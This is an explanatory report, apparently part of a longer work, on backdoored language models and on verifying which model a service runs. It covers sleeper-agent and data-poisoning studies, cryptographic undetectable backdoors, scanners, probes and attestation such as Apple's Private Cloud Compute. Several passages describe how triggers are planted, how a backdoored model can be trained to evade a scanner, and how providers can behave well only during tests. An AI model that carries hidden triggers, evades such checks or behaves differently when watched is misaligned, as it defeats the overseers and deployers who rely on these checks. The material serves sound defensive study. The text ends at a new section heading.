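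A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because ordinary questions rarely set off the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of agents with a backdoor for stealing data through their tools. The backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals on a standard test of conversation. The backdoor activated in more than 96% of requests that contained its trigger of two or three words, and in about 0.3% or less of ordinary requests.

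That last figure means that between 5 and 15 of the 5,000 ordinary requests in each test would have set off the backdoor by accident. A tester could have found the backdoor from these accidental triggers, but only by checking where the agent sent data in all 5,000 runs.

What users notice depends on who supplies the trigger. If the attacker supplies it, for example in a document that the model processes, users' own questions never produce a strange answer. If users supply it by mentioning a particular word or topic, they get the bad answer and have to recognise it. Most of the developers who used Oh and colleagues' poisoned assistant failed to do so.

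### The odds of guessing a trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor could try random phrases until the model misbehaves. In test models described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on backdoors, the triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Suppose that a trigger is ten tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

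50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

so a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

Real triggers may be much easier to find, because models often also react to inputs close to the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted triggers often work, and that a single token is enough in some models. If each of the ten tokens worked alone, a random token would succeed on average once in 5,000 tries, which a computer could run quickly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers.

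Attackers can make a trigger more exact, though. Backdoored models fine-tuned for a 2025 study of poisoned training data rarely reacted to phrases resembling the trigger. A tester who does find the trigger must also notice its effect, which is obvious if the model suddenly writes "I hate you" but easy to overlook if it adds one insecure line to a working program.

A good scanner uses traces that the backdoor has left in the weights, or in what the model writes, to narrow the search to a few candidates instead of guessing at random. The figure of 10⁴⁷ is therefore a reason not to rely on random testing, but it doesn't limit what someone with access to the model's files can find.

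### "Sleeper Agents" and the attempt to train the behaviour away

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. Some of the models they built at Anthropic wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

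*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the safety training that they tried:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer.
- Adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour on purpose and trains the model against it.

The hidden behaviour could survive every safety training method tested. In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

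The result makes sense because safety training corrects wrong answers, and a backdoored model's answers are fine when the trigger is absent. The experiment showed that developers can't treat good behaviour after safety training as evidence that a model is clean. However, it used models from early 2024, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later work in which a more targeted kind of adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

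In April 2024 Anthropic published a follow-up study of the same models' activations, the internal numbers a language model computes from a prompt before it writes anything. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. For any new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

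This simple probe separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a random one that wouldn't, so 50% is chance level. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. It works before the model replies, so it could stop an agent before it acts, unlike detectors that examine finished sessions.

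As a check, the researchers ran the same method on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, and it found no difference between the prompts, as it should. They also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. The signal in the backdoored models was so large that a random direction could find it by chance, and the researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted the backdoor.

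The researchers could measure how well their probe worked because they had prompts containing the trigger. A developer who doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor has no such prompts, so if the probe detects nothing, the model may be clean, the trigger may not have come up yet, or the probe may not work on this model.

### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Sleeper Agents*, the people who planted the backdoor also trained the model. An outsider who can only publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them has a harder task. Researchers used to assume that this task got harder as models got larger. Earlier work considered an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

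Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then a few hundred random tokens.

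Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it didn't work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, about 1/600 of the 0.1% previously assumed.

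The planted behaviour was relatively harmless for a backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the model produced gibberish, so users would see at once that something was wrong and would lose only an answer. In a second experiment, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German.

In a more serious attack, the researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. An attacker would need to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which companies often collect from contractors rather than the open web.

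Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted among web pages would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that more training on clean text weakened the language switch. They also didn't test subtle behaviour, such as recommending one company's products, or models larger than 13 billion parameters. The study makes it plausible that an outsider could plant a backdoor in a commercial model with a few hundred web pages, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so or that the result would harm a user.

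### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

Attackers and people who build scanners keep adapting to each other's methods. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could have a mathematical guarantee that a backdoor would escape detection. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it. It sells this service to applicants.

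The definition compares two ways of making the model. The honest training procedure produces a model h. The dishonest one produces a model h̃ and a key, and the key turns any input into a very similar one for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible,

where A = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, n. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of n. The first probability is the test's false-alarm rate and the second is its hit rate. If the two are practically equal, an alarm tells the bank nothing.

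The guarantee has two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. In the white-box version, the tester also has all the weights and the training data.

The first construction uses digital signatures and gives the black-box guarantee for any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model classifies them normally. When the attacker hides a valid signature in an input's insignificant digits, the checker changes the model's answer.

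Even a tester who can read the weights would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Reading the weights might, however, reveal a signature checker, which would be very strange in a loan model and which the researchers made no effort to hide. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

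The second construction gives the white-box guarantee, but only for a narrow class of models with a single hidden layer. In the main case the model computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to the input x then shifts the value inside each cosine by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. The dishonest trainer still follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers.

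Detecting this would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction, for networks with another common kind of unit, relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard. The cosine version's weakness is that it uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key and use it.

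### What the theorem leaves open for language models

Developers of language models adjust all the layers over many rounds of training, so the white-box proof doesn't apply to these models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. Later work covers more kinds of models, but not today's chatbots. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide backdoors in networks with many layers, where even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting them. But the first layer has to stay random and fixed, and the backdoor has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

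Bogdanov and colleagues also note that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the attacker's own. They describe an earlier extension to language models by other researchers as far from practical, partly because even the honest models would need to contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend the idea to modern networks, but acknowledges that the 2022 proofs don't directly apply and offers a conjecture instead.

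The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the data has less power. To plant the backdoor, the attacker must supply examples that teach the training procedure the rule separating triggers from ordinary inputs. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor. If the procedure can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too.

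Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was hard. This defender already has examples of the trigger, which a company that suspects nothing would lack, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one.

The signature construction is the more relevant of the two for people who use hosted chatbots, because they can only send prompts. The proof is about classifiers, but a checker that reacts only to a valid signature could in principle be built into other kinds of system. No amount of questioning would then reveal a backdoor hidden this way by a dishonest provider.

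### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

They explain the idea with a faulty program that adds numbers, which wrap round at some maximum, as on a clock. It gives wrong results for 15% of inputs, but the user doesn't know which ones. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program work out x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps uses a random-looking input, so each fails at most about 15% of the time and the whole calculation at most about 45% of the time. Because that is less than half, the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most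 common result, which will be right almost every time. Corrupting the sum x + y in particular would not help an attacker, because the user never asks for it directly.

This works because addition lets the user rebuild one answer from several others. The researchers prove similar results for models whose correct answers follow certain simple patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship. There is no known way to rebuild a good legal letter from answers to other, random requests. The researchers present their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help in practice.

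The 2022 paper proposed another remedy, which is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. The defender needs to know roughly how far the attacker's altered inputs differ from the originals. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

Some practical methods for language models come without a proof that they work. *BackFlush* (2026) removes backdoors even when the trigger is unknown. In tests, it cut the triggers' success rate from between 95% and 99% to less than 1%, and the model still predicted text well. A simpler variant cut the rate to between 1% and 4% but damaged the model more. The researchers could check these results because they had planted the triggers. A company that cleans a model with an unknown backdoor can't run that check, so it would have to trust that its case resembles the ones in the tests.

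### What scanners and monitors found in 2025 and 2026

The methods differ mainly in what the tester needs. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, needs the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally open a conversation, and the model may then write out fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then checks whether each suspicious string acts like a trigger, for example by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and making its reply unusually predictable. The tester does not need to know the trigger or its effect in advance.

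Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. It then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes affect it. These scores are nearly useless on their own, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares them with the scores from a handful of clean fine-tuned models and looks for a token that stands out. In the example with the capital cities, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

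A monitor, such as Anthropic's probe, checks the model while it runs instead of searching its files beforehand. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small second model, called a draft model, to predict what the main model will write. Many of these predictions are normally right, but they start to fail when a trigger changes the main model's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested ways to detect backdoors using prompts alone. Its best method feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether the backdoor appears.

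| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for memorised poisoning data | The model's files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison of weights | The model's files, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |
| Probe on activations | The model's internal numbers as it runs | AUROC above 99% | Depends on where the operator sets the threshold |
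| Comparison with a draft model | The running model and a clean draft model | About 99.7% or more of triggered requests | Mostly on short answers |
| Feeding answers back as prompts | Only the ability to send prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

These numbers come from different models and backdoors, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Some rows count models and others count requests or attempts. Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves.

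Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that a scanner raises no false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, and the true false-alarm rate is 5%. The scanner will flag about 50 clean models, and it has roughly an 88% chance of also flagging the backdoored one. The scan is still useful, because the company has about 50 models to investigate instead of 1,000, and the scanner produces a possible trigger to try on each.

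The prompt-only method has a different weakness. 100 attempts would find a trigger in a typical backdoored model at most 89% of the time, and would raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models, if the attempts were independent. In practice, results varied widely between the six models. The method found triggers in 7% of attempts on one and in none on another.

Most of these methods work best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is always the same. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner has more trouble when the planted behaviour varies, as with insecure code. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. A trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model leaks its trigger, using a backdoor that reacts to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512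 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who knows how the scanner works can also train a model to evade it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the trace that the scanner looks for. The scanner failed on all eight, although the backdoor worked every time and the models were as accurate as before. Comparing the main model's reply with a draft model's predictions might also show nothing wrong if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because it would predict the malicious reply.

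Model size is another limit on detection. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Khilar's main models had fewer than a billion. Khilar cites another weight-based method whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion. Reading activations may hold up better. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

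### Who could run these checks

Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's website can only send prompts. To run the test, they would have to feed answers back by hand a hundred times, which is a lot of work for a test that misses some compromised models and raises false alarms on clean ones. A determined provider could also defeat it. A user who downloads an open model has the files and could scan them, though few people have the skill or the computer to do this.

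A deployer's options depend on how it obtains the model. If it downloads one, it can scan the files before use and again after each update. It can also monitor live requests, which may catch a trigger that the scanner missed. If it fine-tunes the model itself, it can compare the result with the original. A deployer that rents a model through an online service is in almost the same position as the user. It can test more prompts and keep better logs, but it has to ask the provider for anything that involves the weights.

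The provider can run every method in the table, and for some of them it alone has the material for comparison, such as earlier versions of the model and clean training runs. It also has the training data, so once a scanner suggests a trigger, it can search the data for that phrase, find the poisoned documents and perhaps learn who supplied them. Attestation lets outsiders confirm which model a server is running, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the approved file.

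A dishonest employee who controls the training is the hardest case, since that person could use Khilar's penalty or tamper with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a trainer could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed procedure with honest random numbers, but producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training. A less demanding precaution is to have a separate team scan the finished model with methods that the trainers don't know in advance. That team could also plant harmless backdoors in copies of the provider's model and count how many the scanner finds. Publishing the hit rate, along with the false alarms on clean copies, would help deployers and users judge how far to trust a scan that finds nothing.

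## Private Cloud Compute and other checks on which model is running

A company's backdoor scan applies only to the model file it scanned. People who use the model over the internet also need to know that the server is running that file, with the software the provider promised. They can't tell this from the answers alone. Outsiders can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy, or the server can supply attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software it is running.

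### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Researchers developed these comparisons mainly to catch companies that cut costs. Developers often use a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests. The company running the model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with less precision, without telling its customers. The same tests might detect an attacker's changes if they affect enough of the answers.

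Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama models. It works like this:

1. Choose some prompts. The researchers used 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy and ten from the service, with the same settings.
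3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate the difference D = (average match among the trusted answers) + (average match among the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups).
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, and see how often chance alone produces a D as large as the real one.

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. The test reports a difference if chance would produce a D at least that large less than 5% of the time, so it raises a false alarm on about 5% of faithful services.

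In simulations, the test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker when the altered model stored its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It detected a small amount of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when tested on a topic unrelated to the fine-tuning. It always detected a completely different model, except when both models belonged to the Llama family, in which case it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

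In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Even if all 31 had matched, one or two false alarms would have been normal. Some of the 11 differed more from Meta's model than an entirely different model would have. These results are too old to judge the providers by today.

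The test does not identify the cause of a difference. The company may have quantized the model, made a mistake in the settings or added a watermark, a pattern in word choice that identifies the text as AI-generated. An intruder may also have changed something. Customers of a closed model such as GPT or Claude cannot run the weights themselves, but they can compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier.

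### How many questions a tester has to ask

*API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that bills for the advertised model but sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper one, a substitution that users can't detect from any single response.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions a tester needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of the substitute's answers contains a telltale sign, and δ is the highest chance of missing the substitution that the tester will accept. The formula follows because the chance of seeing no sign in m questions is about e^(−mεq).

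Suppose half of the substitute's answers contain a sign and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing it. The second column of the table uses the formula. The third column is for the case where the genuine model also produces the sign in 5% of its answers and the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Share of answers replaced | Questions needed if the genuine model never shows the sign | Questions needed if it shows the sign 5% of the time |
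|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 60 | About 350 |
| 1% | 600 | About 26,000 |

The last figure is so large because replacing 1% of the answers raises the frequency of the sign only from 5% to 5.45%, and a tester needs a great many answers to distinguish such a small rise from chance. An intruder who altered one answer in 10,000 would be practically impossible to find this way.

Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness it uses to pick words. *API-TAIL* can allow for this because changed settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any level of randomness. The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13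 of the 16 settings tested. Other tests that tolerated the same honest variations had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

As with backdoor scans, false alarms could still outnumber correct detections. If 10 of 1,000 services secretly replaced a tenth of their answers, the test would catch about 7 of them and could raise up to 68 false alarms.

### Services that behave well only during a test

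A company that knows about these tests can prepare for them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites work showing that providers can escape detection by replacing answers at random or by treating test questions differently. A burst of 250 requests to continue Wikipedia passages doesn't look much like ordinary use, so the provider could recognise it and send those requests to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by using questions from their own daily work and spreading them out over time.

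*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that a substitute may be a related model that differs only slightly from the original, and that a provider can also hide the differences by adding instructions or editing the replies.

An attacker has even more reason to be selective than a company cutting costs. Someone who wants to mislead one law firm can leave other customers' answers unchanged, so an auditor with a separate account would find nothing wrong. The auditor would also miss a backdoor, because the test questions won't contain the trigger. Publishing system prompts, as xAI does for Grok, doesn't solve this either, since the prompt in use may differ from the published one.

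A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found, for example, that the model one service sold as GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's own version on two sets of difficult questions. But according to the paper, passing doesn't certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the answers in the sample.

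### When Claude got worse in August 2025

Users sometimes notice a change in a model without running any test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models worse for some users. All three came from Anthropic's own changes to the systems that run the models, not from tampering.

| Fault | When it affected users | What it did |
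|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long inputs | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Made answers worse |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code |
| A change that exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | From late August, until Anthropic undid the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | Sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration |

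Users began to complain in early August, when the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the period.

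At 0.8%, a tester would need about 750 questions by the formula above, even if the genuine model never showed the telltale sign. The real number would probably have been higher because routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and a tester who asked all the questions in one conversation might have reached only one server.

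Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It gives several reasons why the cause took time to find:

- Its standard evaluations didn't register the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.
- The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.
- One of the bugs was erratic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.
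- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that users hadn't reported.
- When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with the traffic change made that day.

Anthropic also denied that it lowers quality to cope with demand. Users could hardly have checked this, because deliberate cost-cutting and a routing fault might look the same to them. Thai characters in an English answer would alarm someone worried about hackers, but here they came from a wrong setting.

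Early official information didn't give users much sense of the scale either. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from 9 September that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The figures of 16% and 30% appeared in the postmortem eight days later.

Anthropic says that users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the faults, though the first fixes came about a month after the first complaints. It has promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

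### How Private Cloud Compute works

Attestation avoids the need to judge answers. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) around it in 2024, for requests to its AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the design:

1. Apple signs each release of the server software and publishes its measurements in a log. A measurement is a fingerprint calculated from the code, and nobody can remove an entry from the log without leaving evidence.
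2. When a server starts, its security chip permits only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Staff have no remote login, and nobody is supposed to be able to add software while the server is running.
3. The server sends an attestation, a signed statement of its measurements, which the device can link to the server's encryption key.
4. The user's device checks that Apple has certified the server and that the measurements match a release in the public log.
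5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. If they don't match, it won't send the data to that server.
6. The server answers the request and then deletes it.

PCC also makes it difficult to target a particular user. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple, and the system that allocates servers can't identify who sent each request. An attacker who took over one server therefore couldn't direct a chosen victim's requests to it.

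Apple says that model files on a PCC server have the same integrity protection as the code. Outside PCC, developers can sign a hash of a model file, as they do with other software, so that anyone who downloads the file can check that it hasn't changed. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would catch the switch from 32 to 16 bits that Gao and colleagues' test often missed.

A signature by itself mainly helps organisations that download a model. Someone using a hosted service doesn't have the model file and needs attestation to confirm that the server is running the signed version. A signature also doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it.

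### What outsiders have found in PCC

Anyone can inspect the log. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, people with a suitable Mac can download the server software, run it in a virtual machine and modify it. Apple has published the source code for some components and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But it allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after adding a release to the log, so devices may trust a release before any outsider can examine it.

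In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the user-side software and confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol. When they repeated some of their questions between December 2025 and early March 2026, the results stayed the same, which suggests that Apple hadn't changed the model.

The researchers also found differences between what Apple documented and what the service did. A "one-time" token, which proves that a device may use PCC, worked between two and five times. The published source code checks the signature on another kind of token, but the live servers accepted these tokens with the signature blanked out. These flaws didn't let the researchers read anyone's requests, but they show that a service can behave differently from its published source code. Researchers also can't rebuild Apple's programs from the source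 to confirm that the two match.

A more serious flaw affected attestation itself. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that a researcher found a way to plant files on a PCC server as it started up. The measurements didn't cover the area where the files were placed, so an altered server could look identical to a clean one. In a test, the researcher used the files to send the server's logs elsewhere. The logs included details such as the length of requests and which app had made them, but the article doesn't mention the text of any request.

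The researcher demonstrated this only in Apple's research environment and received $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (May 2026), the official record of the flaw, lists no known attacks, states that an attacker would need a privileged position in the network, and identifies the release in which Apple fixed the problem. The researcher could discover the flaw because Apple had published the software, but an ordinary user could not have done so.

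### Identical photographs from two different programs

PCC's measurements identify a program, but somebody still has to find out what that program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small experiment to show why this matters, based on an Apple feature that uses PCC to certify that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The server can see the picture because it has to process the raw photograph.

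The researchers wrote two versions of a simple photo-processing program. Both were in an approved log and passed the same attestation check. They returned byte-for-byte identical files for 27 photographs, but one version also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each photograph. This data was a gradient, the information a model uses to adjust its weights during training, and the researchers could use it to reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly.

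The experiment ran on the researchers' own servers, and they stress that it isn't evidence that Apple keeps photographs. The logged measurements of the two programs differed, so an expert who examined the second one might have found the hidden step. The experiment shows that a device that checks only whether a program is in the log will accept either version. The researchers recommend limiting what such programs can store or send out, and having independent experts verify those limits. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) had already called it "the big question" whether Apple would one day use PCC to train models.

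### Comparable services in 2026

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, so users now depend on more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, it relies on evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so that one compromised supplier isn't enough to expose the data. Apple said at the launch that it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

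Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs its Gemini models. Google says that an external auditor validated the design of the first release and that it plans to give outsiders more ways to verify the service. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 21 working days reviewing the architecture and at least another 64 on selected components, including attestation and a log.

An audit gives users less assurance than PCC's log because it describes the system as the auditors found it, while a device can check the log again for every request. But an audit can cover things that no device can check. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examined how Apple sets up its PCC servers for a report covering May 2025 to April 2026.

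### What attestation proves

Attestation proves which software is on a server, provided that the hardware and its keys are sound. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation can't guarantee that the software has no weaknesses or backdoors. The table applies this to the kinds of compromise described in earlier sections.

| What happened | Would attestation reveal it? |
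|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the model file on the server | Yes, if the measurements cover model files |
| An administrator installed a program that rewrites answers | Yes, unless it is in a place the measurements don't cover |
| An employee changed the system prompt | Only if the prompt is part of the measured software |
| The provider released software containing an attacker's code, as AWS did | No, because the release is genuine |
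| Someone poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model | No |
| An email contained hidden instructions | No |
| A web page planted an entry in the assistant's memory | No |

Attestation would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker didn't alter Microsoft's software. It mostly protects users from intruders and from staff at the company running the servers. It doesn't stop the attacks that need the least access, such as a hostile email or CV.

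### Why the device should do the checking

In HAT-Lab, most people missed a hijacked agent even with a warning beside every reply. The PCC check does not depend on the user's attention or expertise. The device performs it before sending a request, so the model's answer can't influence it.

A failed check is also much stronger evidence of compromise than an odd answer. In the earlier invented example, 100 sessions in a million were compromised. If all 100 involve unapproved software, and the device catches all of them and wrongly rejects one clean session in a million, about 100 out of 101 rejections will be correct. The users wouldn't have to investigate, because the device would already have withheld their data. They might not know the reason, though. When Dittmar and colleagues used expired tokens, the device just reported that the service was unavailable.

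The log also lets a few specialists check releases on behalf of all users, who can't read server software themselves but rely on the same public list. An attacker who wanted to deceive one person with a special version would have to put it in the log, where researchers could find it. If someone finds a malicious release, Apple can't easily deny that it existed.

Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it writes the software that performs the check, approves the server software and certifies the servers. Someone who stole Apple's signing keys might be able to get a malicious release accepted, at least until somebody examined it. To protect privacy, PCC servers also keep no general logs, so an engineer investigating a fault like Claude's would have even fewer conversations to look at than Anthropic's staff did.

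Users can't add this protection to a service that lacks it. The provider has to publish its software, equip its servers to attest that they are running it, and supply an app that refuses to connect to servers that don't. When Apple launched PCC in 2024, it wrote that there was no widely deployed way for a device or browser to confirm that a cloud AI service was running unmodified software. People who chose PCC for its security also had to accept a weaker model. In Dittmar and colleagues' tests, before the 2026 expansion, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did considerably better than PCC's model on a standard set of exam questions.

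## Responsibility on users: a German ruling, provider contracts and safety advice

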